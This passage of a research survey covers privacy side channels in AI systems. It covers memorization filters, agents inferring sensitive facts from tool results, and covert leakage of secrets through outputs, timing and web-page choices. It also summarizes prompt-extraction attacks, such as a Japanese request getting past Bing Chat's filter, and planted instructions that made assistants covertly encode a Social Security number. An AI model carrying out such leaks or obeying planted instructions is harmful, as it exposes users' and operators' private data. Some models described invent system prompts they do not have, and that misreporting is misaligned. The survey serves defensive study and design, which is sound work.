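*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes several leaks that privacy filters cause. One comes from memorization filters, which some services use to block output that repeats the model's training data word for word. If the filter works perfectly, a passage that gets through cannot have been in the training data. A passage that doesn't appear is harder to interpret, because the filter may have blocked it or the model may have had no reason to write it. The researchers found ways to distinguish these cases, and could then tell almost perfectly whether a text was in the training data.

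The researchers tested such a filter in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, using dated changes to a popular open-source project. With the filter on, Copilot could produce the code from every tested change made after October 2021. They inferred that GitHub had last collected training data in that month, which matched the date for other OpenAI models of the time. Some older code also got through, so the inference rests on the overall pattern rather than any single result.

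Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether a filter could expose a complete secret. They gave three small GPT-Neo models a filter that treated 1,000 private cryptographic keys as training data, and they recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 queries on average. The models had never been trained on the keys, so the filter caused the whole leak. The success rate was almost the same for all three models, even though the largest was more than twenty times the size of the smallest.

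The researchers tested a simple filter that they had built themselves, and a limit on queries would have greatly slowed the attack. The same reasoning applies to a similar filter that an agent's operator might use to stop answers from copying confidential documents, though the experiment did not cover that case.

These leaks also bypass differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect a model. The limit covers the training process but not a filter that reacts to one particular document. Removing duplicates from the training data causes a similar problem, even though developers often do it partly for privacy. The limit is set by a number, ε, and higher values mean weaker protection. In a test with 256 planted near-copies of one picture, when the model was trained with a nominal ε of 1, the real ε of the whole system was at least 7.5. With a nominal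 ε of 3, it was at least 22. The researchers still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorize repeated material much more readily.

Another filter leaked what other users had submitted. It recorded everyone's queries and rejected any new one that closely resembled an earlier one, to catch attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts. The researchers submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then tried those images again along with 1,000 new ones. From the rejections, they could identify every image that had been submitted before, with no false alarms. A guardrail that pools requests from a whole company could leak in the same way. Keeping each user's history separate would prevent this leak, but the guardrail would then miss an attacker who uses several accounts.

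Later work has extended the idea to the selection of training data, since developers often train on only part of what they collect. *CoLA* (2026) describes attacks that infer which examples a developer included or left out, even when only the selection method or the approximate proportion is public. People can therefore lose some privacy even if their records were not used to train the model.

### Harmless tool results that add up

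An agent can also leak information that no filter would have found in any of its sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing a weekly expense report. It finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a recent search about non-compete clauses. Each item is fairly ordinary, but the assistant combines them and tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

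The researchers built 1,000 synthetic cases of this type. Each case offered six tools, and the agent needed results from two to five of them to do its task. No single result supported the sensitive conclusion, but the needed results together did. The task never required the agent to mention that conclusion, and nobody in the scenario was trying to extract it.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and in 88.6% of cases the final answer stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion. Leakage rose from 78.7% when two results were needed to 93.4% when five were needed. Language models scored completion and leakage, and people who checked a sample agreed with the scores 90.3% of the time.

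Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little. Across four models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, three different instructions cut leakage from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. With reasoning on, the best instruction cut leakage from 81.4% to 69.8%. Qiao and colleagues also trained one model to avoid these disclosures. On a separate set of 500 cases, its leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, and it completed almost as many tasks as before.

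The researchers wrote every case to make the inference possible, so these rates don't measure how often real assistants do this, but they do show that checking each tool result separately is not enough. A sanitizer that worked this way would pass every result. It wouldn't cause the leak, but it wouldn't stop it either. Even a censor from controlled query evaluation would stop the leak only if somebody had listed "may be looking for another job" as a secret.

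Information can also leak through the model's reasoning if the interface displays it and only the final answer is sanitized. In 440 of 4,000 cases, the sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

### What an outsider can predict from a conversation

In that benchmark, the agent draws the conclusion itself, but an agent may also give out clues that let the other person draw it. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) measures both possibilities. In one scenario, an agent represents a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a claim. Its instructions mark some of the patient's details as unsuitable for disclosure. Another language model plays the insurer and tries to learn one of those details over up to 100 exchanges.

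Das and colleagues call a direct leak "explicit leakage." The more successful of two automated adversaries obtained the patient's family medical history in 75% of conversations. In a second scenario, about scheduling job interviews, the highest leakage rates were 45% for confidential meetings and 55% for other job interviews.

Implicit leakage means that the conversation contains enough clues to predict the detail. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary correctly inferred depression. Das and colleagues counted a leak when at least 90% of the adversary's repeated guesses were correct. By this measure, the two adversaries learned patients' mental health conditions in 70% and 60% of conversations. The guesses could also draw on anything the agent had stated outright, so these figures do not isolate the effect of indirect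 clues.

The adversary guessed wrong for every patient without a mental health condition, often because it mistook a general discussion of depression or anxiety for a hint. The auditor knew the true answers and could discard these predictions, but a real attacker could not. An attacker could therefore rely on a prediction of "depression" much less than one might expect from the 70% rate. Each test also covered only 20 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

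In the successful conversations, the probability the predictor gave to the correct condition rose by up to about 0.9, so the predictor was not simply repeating an initial guess. The agent had privacy instructions but no separate filter. A filter that masked diagnoses but not drug names would not have removed the sertraline clue.

### Traces of a secret in ordinary text

A hidden fact can affect a reply even when the reply contains no clue a person would notice, as Holtzman and West found with secret words and stories. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* reports a larger test on eight commercial models. Each model had a random number and instructions never to reveal it, and all of them refused to give it when asked directly. The researchers then gave the eight models unrelated tasks and trained small language models to guess the number from the text of the replies.

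Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked every two-digit number in the test. With four digits, Opus leaked 82% of the numbers and Gemini leaked 44%. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits recovered, compared with 10% for guessing. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing at four digits or more.

These figures are the best case for an attacker, because the researchers chose the most revealing task and decoding method for each model. Tasks that involved writing numbers leaked the most, while open-ended tasks and longer conversations leaked almost nothing. The attacker also has to know the secret's length and query the same model extensively in advance to train the decoder.

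The researchers attribute the leak to the models avoiding the number they are protecting. When they put several numbers of the same length in a model's input, the decoder recovered only the protected one. If so, the protection causes the leak, much as a memorization filter does, except that the model does its own filtering. Across the eight models, those that avoided the number more also leaked more, but most of that correlation comes from the difference between the six models that leaked and the two that did not.

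More emphatic secrecy instructions made the leak worse in some models. The decoder got about 5% of Opus's digits right with a short instruction, which is no better than guessing, and 64% with a long and forceful one. Gemini leaked heavily whatever the wording.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that instructions had the opposite effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt and had the model write lists of random numbers. From one list, they could tell which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a later run, stricter instructions reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 44.0%.

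The two results don't necessarily conflict. The commercial models received orders of varying forcefulness to keep a number secret. Bhardwaj and colleagues told Qwen not to let the password affect its numbers, to act as if there were no password, or to expect an audit for leaks. An instruction about the side channel may work better than a more forceful order to keep the secret, but nobody has compared the two on the same model.

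The Qwen experiment also tested a filter that discarded every list containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. Accuracy stayed above 73%. Using about 20 filtered lists for each PIN, the researchers identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities. The filter failed to stop the leak because the remaining numbers still contained traces of the PIN. In a real system, a filter that removed the PIN from every reply would also leak a little information, because any number that got through could not be the PIN.

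This attack requires a copy of the model and a good approximation of its system prompt, so it mainly concerns operators who use models that anyone can download. It worked much less well when a different model analysed Qwen's lists. The leak also disappeared when the task left little room for variation, such as listing whole numbers from 1 to 10. This is consistent with the harmless copying task in which Gemini's output showed no sign of the protected code.

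Most of what a personal assistant holds is in words, which are harder to score than numbers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* also tested whether Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies revealed which personal memories, such as a health condition, were in its input. A trained classifier detected 64% of the memories present and wrongly reported 32% of those absent. At a stricter setting, with 2.4% false alarms, it detected 14.0%, compared with 8.2% for a language model that looked only for explicit mentions. The signal was real but fairly weak, and the test covered only one user's profile.

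An attacker who can plant instructions in an agent's input can cause leaks as well as read accidental traces. In the same paper, hidden instructions led two assistants to encode a US Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of their replies. The researchers recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also wrote the number out openly in 69 trials, where a filter searching for it could have found it, but Gemini never wrote it openly.

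### Web pages an agent chooses to open

An agent's actions can leak information even if it writes nothing to the attacker. When an agent researches a question on the web, the user's request and stored details influence which pages it opens, and a website's owner can see which of the site's pages the agent requests. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested what a hostile website could infer from those choices, using four agents, each with three models.

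The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the attacker's inferences that were right with the share of the true facts the attacker found. A perfect score is 1. The attack averaged 0.89 for the concepts in users' questions and 0.80 for facts in their profiles. When the researchers replaced the agent's real choices with random ones in one of the setups, the score for questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10. The information therefore came from the agent's choices rather than from guesses about what people usually ask.

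The setting favoured the attacker. The researchers used a fixed copy of part of the web and placed links to the hostile site on 2,600 pages that trial runs had shown the agents were likely to visit. An ordinary attacker would have to get links onto suitable pages without knowing the agent's route. Even so, 6% of attempts on one set of questions and 17% on the other produced nothing the attacker could use, and the scores for questions exclude those attempts.

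Four existing defences did not cause the leak, but they also failed to stop it, lowering the scores by at most 0.03. They included a filter on tool inputs and outputs and a system that tracks where sensitive data goes. Neither had anything to flag, because the agent sent no sensitive text and opening a relevant page was part of its job.

Liang and colleagues then changed how the agent retrieved pages. Their system first downloads every page linked from a site, whatever the user wants, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. If the agent needs more, the system mixes those requests with random ones. As with a simulatable auditor, the first download reveals nothing about the user because it does not depend on the user. Both scores fell to 0.39, but the system downloaded 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages. The attacker still found 91% of the true concepts in the users' questions, but only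 29% of the attacker's inferences were correct.

### What a placeholder reveals

Many sanitizers replace a protected value with a label. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a typical setup: the model, its provider and the operator's logs all receive labels such as "PERSON_1" or "PHONE_NUMBER_2", and the operator's software can restore the real values later. A label shows that a value exists and what type it is. If the numbering is consistent, it also shows when two passages refer to the same person. In a colleague's absence record, "DIAGNOSIS_1" is an existence leak because it reveals that there is a diagnosis, although the unmasked record would have revealed the diagnosis itself too. *PromptGraph* (2026) therefore treats inferring a hidden value's type as a separate risk from recovering the value.

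A placeholder can also leak information that the unsanitized output would not have revealed. Suppose a company has a secret project called Juniper, and an employee asks the assistant to summarize a public article about garden shrubs. If the sanitizer replaces "juniper" in the summary with "CONFIDENTIAL_PROJECT_1", the employee learns the project's name by comparing the summary with the article, much as a guardrail's block can confirm a value.

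Masks can also reveal the length of the text they hide. *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) showed that words under black boxes in PDF files can be identified even after the text itself is removed, because the positions of the remaining letters show how much space the missing ones took up. A row of asterisks, one for each character, reveals length more directly, while a label of fixed size avoids the problem.

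Replacing placeholder labels with realistic substitutes, such as an invented name for a real one, has so far shown only a small measured advantage. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared the two methods by having a language model try to recover the original values from 100 messages. The model recovered 1.53% of the values from the labelled versions and none from the versions with substitutes. This fits the idea that an attacker can use visible labels to see where to look, but at that rate the difference is probably only a handful of values.

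Labels often leak because the agent needs the information in them. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes software that removes private details from agents' transcripts. In its test, agents succeeded 16.7% of the time with generic redaction, 66.7% with labels that gave the type of detail removed, and 83.3% with SlotGuard's own replacements. Those replacements preserve details such as a file name's extension, which anyone else who reads the transcript can also see.

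In another part of that work, 23.5% of planted credentials were still recoverable with typed labels, because the sanitizer missed parts of some credentials that were split up or embedded in other text. Masking can fail to hide private data even when the software knows exactly which fields are private. *TRAP* (2026), which tests whether models can finish tasks without disclosing private details, found that parts of a value sometimes stayed visible outside the mask. It also found that a visible age and month of birth could help a model work out a hidden date of birth.

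Context is even harder to remove. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested texts that identified people only through their roles and relationships, such as a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. A language model judged that at least 95% of the texts still identified their subject after either redaction or rewording, the same as with no protection. The test had only 20 samples, and there is some reason to distrust the model's judgments. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) found that a language model and human readers hardly agreed on whether facts had survived masking. The model judged the facts to be intact, but the humans could infer only 24 to 53% of them, down from 100% before masking.

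How much anyone can infer also depends on what else they know. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) tested how well language models fill in masked passages and found that they did much better when they could consult a closely related document. Locations, numbers and demographic details were easier to restore than names and other unique identifiers. An employee who reads a masked report about colleagues may already know most of the locations and dates in it.

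## What has been seen in deployed systems

In most public reports of leaks from deployed AI systems, somebody asks for the hidden instructions and the model prints them in its answer. Fewer reports describe error messages that contained passwords or internal details. Only a few describe people learning something hidden from a difference between responses, such as a name that made a chatbot fail or a reply that took unusually long.

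### Instructions that models printed

In security research, prompt extraction means getting a system to disclose its system prompt or something stored in it. An early target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. In 2023, a Twitter user claimed to have obtained its confidential instructions, but outsiders had no original to check them against.

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested extraction on prompts they already knew. They gave 11 models hundreds of test prompts and sent up to 105 prepared requests to extract each prompt. They counted an attempt as successful if the result contained at least 90% of the prompt's text. By this measure, they recovered 86% of the prompts from GPT-4 and about 68% from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model.

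Zhang and colleagues then tested real services, including Bing Chat, whose prompt included an instruction not to discuss the prompt. A request for it in English failed, but the same request in Japanese produced it. They thought Bing Chat probably had a filter that blocked replies containing the prompt word for word, which a translation would not trigger. The failure in English suggested to them that there was a hidden filter, but the prompt itself came from the reply to the Japanese request.

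The researchers built and tested such a filter, which returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words or word fragments with the prompt. It reduced extraction to zero for three models, including GPT-4. But when the researchers asked models to disguise their output, they recovered 68 to 80% of the prompts from the largest Llama 2 model. They never based a request on an earlier reply, so the study did not test what an attacker could learn from blocked replies.

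Later in 2023, OpenAI began letting customers build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, uploaded files and tools. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) say they can function as agents because they can search websites, run code and consult the files. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reports that prepared requests exposed almost all of the instructions in most of the GPTs tested, and also retrieved their files.

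The largest survey is by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They took a random 5% of the 349,000 custom GPTs in an earlier catalogue of OpenAI's store and could still reach 14,904 of them. Their software sent each one prepared requests, and 92.2% leaked their system prompts. (One passage of the paper gives 92.9%.)

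That percentage is probably a poor estimate of how often a well-protected prompt leaks, since many creators may never have told their GPT to keep its instructions secret. The survey also defined success by the kind of reply the GPT gave, and did not require the reply to match the creator's original text.

In 2026, researchers began to use AI agents to ask models for their instructions. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive attack agent that tracked which approaches had worked on each target and used that record to choose the next one. The paper reports that the agent obtained instructions from all 41 models tested, 33 of them after a single direct request. Failures helped the agent decide what to try next, but it still got the instructions from the models' answers.

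None of these studies reconstructed a system prompt from refusals or errors. The later audit of 363 models compared refusals in some conversations but did not recover any complete code that way.

### Prompts that may never have existed

A model can also output a made-up system prompt. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a May 2026 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to call a model. He reports that neither company's models had a system prompt when called this way, but their responses readily claimed that there was one, and further prompting produced plausible, invented text.

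This casts doubt on some of the 41 successes that Zheng and colleagues reported, because they also reached the models through an API. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar results. Only one model, xAI's Grok, produced actual prompt text. About two thirds gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model could have learned in training.

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on other companies' output, which is a reasonable explanation. A model with its developer's name in its system prompt would be unlikely to get it wrong, though, so these 11 may have had no system prompt naming the developer to extract.

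The researchers defend their measure with controlled tests, where consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.94. But every model in those tests had a real prompt, so the tests can't rule out that a model without one would invent much the same text each time. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy.

The evidence is better for a few products. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the prompt extracted from Grok scored 0.89 against the one xAI had published. Prompts extracted from two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, scored 0.87 and 0.67. Anthropic's Claude Code printed its instructions on request. Its subagents, which handle parts of a task, refused at first but later disclosed theirs, and one set of those instructions scored 0.94.

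Anyone could already read the prompts of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of coding agents' instructions, found the first two in public code repositories and extracted the third from Claude Code's published software package. Researchers can properly check an extracted prompt only if they can get the original some other way, so the best-verified leaks tend to be of prompts that were not really secret.

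### Secrets in error messages

Error messages have leaked passwords from agents' tools, at least in demonstrations. PolicyLayer had found no public incident of this kind by April 2026, but two advisories from August 2026 describe flaws that could lead to one.

The tool server mcp-searxng lets agents search the web through a search engine called SearXNG. An operator could include the search engine's username and password in its address. According to the advisory in CIRCL's *Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information*, a page in a Luxembourg vulnerability database, the server returned the whole address in an error message if the address failed validation. It also sent the address in a log message whenever an agent's software connected, so the password could leak even without an error.

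The project already had a function to remove passwords from addresses, but these parts of the code did not use it. Version 1.12.0 fixed the flaw. The advisory describes a demonstration with invented credentials and does not report a theft. By default, the server runs on the same machine as the agent's software, which limits who can see the message.

The other advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-73844* (2026), concerns CKAN MCP Server, which lets agents query open-data portals. When a request failed, the server returned the raw error to the caller, which could include internal network addresses, database errors and fragments of a stack trace. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity (3.7 out of 10). Such details are rarely useful to an attacker by themselves, but they can help in planning other attacks.

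Advisories reveal little about how common these leaks are in agents. By October 2026, GCVE's *Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information* listed 970 vulnerabilities of this class, but it covers all software, and its most recent entry was for a WordPress plugin. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of known flaws in MCP software, found that most were severe and came from failures to check input. It examined six serious cases in detail, including command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the server. An error message that reveals too much is a minor problem by comparison, and people may be less inclined to report it.

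In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. The testing software flagged 18 of them (4%) for exposing credentials, a category that covers errors, logs and ordinary tool results. It flagged 52 (13%) for mishandling malformed requests, for example by returning stack traces or internal file paths.

These percentages are probably too high for MCP servers in general. The sample excludes servers that required a login before responding to the tester, which leaves those run by more careless operators. The software also raised several hundred flags across all categories, but Padilla reported only 68 vulnerabilities, so many of the flags may have been minor or mistaken.

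*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to trace whether private data could flow into a tool's results, errors or logs in the source code of 10,655 MCP servers. It found at least one such path in 1,317 of them, or 12.4%. The total combines all these routes, and a path in the code doesn't prove that any data travelled along it. The paper also explains that developers overlook the problem because nothing in the code looks like sending data out. A developer writes an ordinary error message for debugging, and the agent's software passes it to a model that often runs on another company's computers.

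A password that leaks this way may keep working for a long time. PolicyLayer cites the security company Cyata, which analyzed more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 53% relied on long-lived fixed credentials.

OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a list of security risks that is still in beta, puts exposed secrets first and names debug traces as one place attackers may find them. The eighth item is the lack of detailed logs, which investigators need after an incident. Operators therefore have to log tool calls in detail while keeping passwords out of the logs.

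### An error that mentioned a signature

An error message can reveal part of a system's design even when it contains no secret. Green was connecting an agent to Claude when Anthropic's API returned an error about a signature in a "thinking" block. These blocks hold an encrypted copy of the model's private reasoning. Anthropic sends them to the customer's software, which can't read them but returns them with the next message so that the model can continue.

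This was a small leak. The API documentation already described the blocks as opaque data that customers should simply send back. But Green learned from the error that the company protected the blocks against tampering, and a cryptographer could guess that it had a reason to. Green spent a weekend testing them.

The protection against tampering worked, but both companies accepted old, unaltered blocks in new conversations and from other accounts. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. In one test with an OpenAI model, a social security number from the reasoning in one account appeared in the model's reply to another account. However, most replayed blocks had no visible effect, and models instructed to keep something secret mostly kept it secret.

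Green also found a side channel. In an application built for the test, the system prompt contained a secret that the model's visible answer never disclosed. But Green could get the model to reason for longer when one bit of the secret was 1 than when it was 0. The difference appeared in the size of the encrypted block, the number of tokens (the units of text that providers count and bill) and the response time. Green recovered planted secrets this way in a test with ten trials for each of eight bits.

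This is the clearest example here of a commercial model leaking a secret through its behaviour rather than its words, but Green chose the secret and wrote the application, so no real secret was exposed. The model also had to comply with a request to reason about the secret, so the leak would not occur in ordinary use.

Green reported the replays and the side channel to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the results, and Green's scripts arrived too late to change its answer. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation for developers.

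Ordinary tool servers also leak information through the timing and size of their responses. One server in Padilla's tests took 11.9 seconds to answer a request when a comparable one took 0.3, and Padilla concluded that it had tried to contact an internal cloud service on an outsider's behalf. A change in the size of another server's responses confirmed a flaw in how it handled database queries. In both cases, the weakness could be detected without any private record appearing in a reply.

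### Names that made ChatGPT fail

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". It would start to answer, delete its text and show the error "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

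In the blog entry *3rd December 2024*, Willison (2024) lists six affected names and notes that the problem occurred only in the consumer apps. OpenAI's models could produce all of the names when called through the API. This suggests that a filter in the apps blocked the answers, rather than the model refusing to give them.

The error was the same for every name on the list and gave no reason. But other names worked normally, so a user could find out whether a particular person was on the list by asking about them. Login pages can reveal which usernames exist in a similar way.

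It was much harder to work out why someone was on the list. Reddit users speculated, without evidence, that the block was connected to David Mayer de Rothschild. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and soon fixed the problem. The other names stayed blocked. A spokesman would not discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to another report in the database.

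Many of the people on the list, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had complained that ChatGPT made false and damaging statements about them. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused Benj Edwards of Ars Technica of presenting speculation about the reason for the blocks as knowledge. Edwards replied that the reason was known, and that OpenAI had created the filter in April 2023 after its dispute with Hood. His account fits most of the names, but OpenAI said it had blocked Mayer's name by mistake, so anyone who had inferred a complaint from that block would have been wrong.

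If the filter was meant to protect people's privacy, it partly undermined that purpose. Someone who had complained privately to OpenAI would probably not want strangers to be able to guess that from an error message. Ordinary users found this leak in the live product without any technical skill.

### Reasons that interfaces give by design

Developers who call a model through an API often don't have to guess at the cause of a block, as ChatGPT's users did. For example, Microsoft's and Anthropic's interfaces can return a category for the block. OpenAI reports how many tokens a model used for hidden reasoning, and that count was one of the signals Green relied on.

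These fields are all deliberate. Customers need token counts to understand their bills, and a developer who can see why a filter blocked something can correct a false alarm. In the names case, people got no reason, and some suspected a bug while others suspected that a famous family was involved.

A category label normally reveals something about the provider's rules but nothing about a customer's records. It reveals more when the blocked text depends on a record, as in Suto's example of a guardrail that blocks medical conditions, because the label shows exactly which rule caused the block. None of the cases above depended on a refusal code or a content category.

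### Whether a system prompt should be a secret

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* argues that system prompts should not be treated as secrets or used as a security control, although much of the concern about prompt extraction assumes they ought to be secret. On this view, the mistake is to put a database password in the prompt, or to rely on the model to enforce the prompt's rules about which users may see which records. An application that keeps passwords elsewhere and checks permissions in ordinary code would lose little if its prompt leaked.

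xAI publishes Grok's prompt, and OpenAI and Google include the instructions for their coding agents in public code. A version of Claude 3's prompt was public by March 2024. Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt shortly afterwards, and their copy differed from the public version by only a few sentences, perhaps because Anthropic had updated it.

A leaked prompt can harm other operators. Zhang and colleagues point out that people buy and sell prompts, and that for many products the prompt is the main difference between the product and the underlying model. A rival could copy such a product by copying its prompt. The prompts of deployed assistants also contain rules about what to refuse and when to make exceptions. Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows of an exception can write a request that appears to qualify for it.

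OWASP's examples include prompts that contain credentials, user roles and a bank's transaction limits. These are illustrations rather than incidents, so they don't show how many real prompts contain such things. A bank can enforce a transaction limit in code, where it holds even if everybody knows it. An instruction about when a customer's story sounds suspicious would be harder to enforce this way, because the model needs the instruction in its context to apply it.

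Telling a model to keep its prompt secret offers little protection. In controlled tests of four models, Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts from 0.72 to 0.68. A long description of known attacks lowered it to 0.59. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction raised the similarity slightly.

OWASP also argues that hiding the wording of an application's rules doesn't keep the rules secret, because attackers who use the application and watch its results will "almost certainly" work out many of its restrictions. It offers no measurements, but the names case supports the claim, since users identified entries on ChatGPT's list without seeing its code. One of OWASP's examples is a prompt that tells the model to give a fixed apology whenever a user asks about another user. If the model uses that apology only in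 this situation, a user can learn to recognize the rule from it.

OWASP's advice is sound, but it helps less with hidden state outside the prompt. Even if the staff assistant's operator published the entire prompt, they would still have to prevent the assistant's errors from revealing who has a sick-leave record.

### What disclosure records miss

Few side-channel leaks in agents have been reported publicly, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. When an agent prints its system prompt, people can easily recognize the leak and share a screenshot. Showing that an agent's refusals depend on a secret is harder, because it takes many trials and knowledge of the secret, which outsiders usually lack.

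Companies also publish advisories only for problems they accept as flaws. Neither company treated Green's side channel as a vulnerability, and it is public only because Green wrote about it. Other researchers who got the same response may have moved on without publishing.

Known flaws can also go unpublished for months. When Padilla wrote up the server tests, 49 of the 68 advisories were still under embargo to give developers time for fixes. Many servers disappear sooner than that. Of the 464 that Padilla found on one day in July, 193 were gone three days later. The tests also excluded servers that run on a user's own machine, as mcp-searxng does by default.

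Other mistakes inflate the number of direct leaks. Invented prompts make extraction look more successful than it is, and a scan of source code can count paths that no data ever takes. Neither mistake makes up for the gap in reports of inferred leaks.

Covert probing is the hardest part to estimate. An employee who learns of a colleague's illness from an error message has no reason to tell anyone. A single ordinary question would be unlikely to stand out even in the detailed logs that OWASP recommends.

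## Uniform error handling in agents and its limits

Operators rarely hear about a leak that only a curious employee has noticed, so the system has to prevent such leaks. The usual method is uniform error handling: returning the same response to outsiders whatever caused the failure, and recording the real cause in private logs. One generic message can be nearly enough for a login page, but an agent needs further changes because its model reads the error before the user does and can act on it.

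### Changing the staff assistant

Suppose the staff assistant still has its original three replies, and only a person's manager may see that person's sick-leave record. The operator's first fix is to have the software check permission before looking anything up. Ordinary code takes the employee's identity from the company login, never from the conversation, and checks whether that employee is the colleague's manager. If not, the software denies the request without querying the database. The denial is therefore the same, and takes about the same time, whether or not a record exists.

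The access rule itself must not depend on what the record contains. If the company reserved records of long illnesses for senior managers, an ordinary manager who could open every team member's record except one would learn from the denial that this person had been ill for a long time.

The operator then replaces the error messages with a single one, such as "I can't complete that request". The permission check already treats all unauthorized employees alike, but an agent can often reach the same record through several tools, and the developer of one of them may have put the checks in the wrong order. A single reply hides the result of that mistake, as well as the connection address and password that a broken database might include in its error text. Status codes, content categories and any panel that shows users the raw results of tool calls have to be uniform too.

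The system records the real cause in a private log under a reference number, which the employee sees with the generic reply. The log doesn't close any leak by itself, but it lets the operator's staff diagnose faults that the reply hides. Every failure should have a random number. If outages and denials had numbers of different lengths, for instance, the number would reveal the cause. The help desk also has to follow the permission rule, or an employee could learn the cause by phoning and reading out the number.

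Finally, the operator keeps the cause from the model. MCP software normally passes a tool's errors on to the model, so the tool server has to substitute the generic message before it sends anything back. The employee now sees the following:

| Situation | Original reply | New reply | Private log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the manager, record exists | "you are not permitted" | generic reply | denied, not the manager |
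| Not the manager, no record | "no such record" | generic reply | denied, not the manager |
| Not the manager, database down | "the service failed" | generic reply | denied, not the manager |
| Manager, no record | "no such record" | "no sick leave on record" | lookup succeeded |
| Manager, database down | "the service failed" | generic reply | database unreachable |

When the employee isn't the manager, even the log entry is the same whether or not a record exists, because the software never checks for one. Someone who stole the log would see who had asked about whom, but these denials would reveal nothing about anyone's health. A manager who asks about a healthy colleague still gets a real answer.

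Withholding the cause from the model works however the model behaves. Let C be the real cause of a failure, M everything the model receives, and R everything the model then writes or does. If C can affect R only through M, information theory guarantees that

I(C;R) ≤ I(C;M)

If M is the same for every cause, the right-hand side is 0, so the model's response leaks nothing about the cause. The model might still tell the employee that the record is restricted, but this would be a guess, which it would make just as often if there were no record. The guarantee doesn't cover timing, which can reach the employee without passing through the model.

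### Keeping the record out of the model's input

The same reasoning applies to the sick-leave record. An operator who loads the record into the model's input and teaches the model to refuse has to rely on every reply being safe. The audit of 363 models showed that most will eventually print a protected code, and that even a refusal can reveal part of one. If the record never enters the model's input, the model can neither print it nor react to it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, similarly recommends that deterministic code limit the flow of information before and after the model runs, because the model's own behaviour is not reliable enough.

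A record that an agent needs for its work is harder to withhold from it than a database password. One approach is information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and checks the label before sending the data anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft design called FIDES, in which one kind of label lists the people who may read the data. If the agent combines two records, only people who may read both may read the result.

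FIDES can also store a tool's result under a variable name and show the main model only the name. If a manager asks the assistant to forward a sick-leave record to the payroll department, the main model can write a tool call that sends the named variable, and ordinary software fills in the contents. If the manager wants a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the record and puts the summary in another variable, so the main model doesn't need to read the record or the summary.

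Some tasks can't be done this way because the next step depends on what the data contains. For these, the separate model can return one of a few allowed answers, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer limits the influence of any hidden instructions in the data to one bit. This tightly limits an attacker who wants to take control of the agent, but it doesn't protect a secret that is itself a single bit, such as whether somebody is on sick leave.

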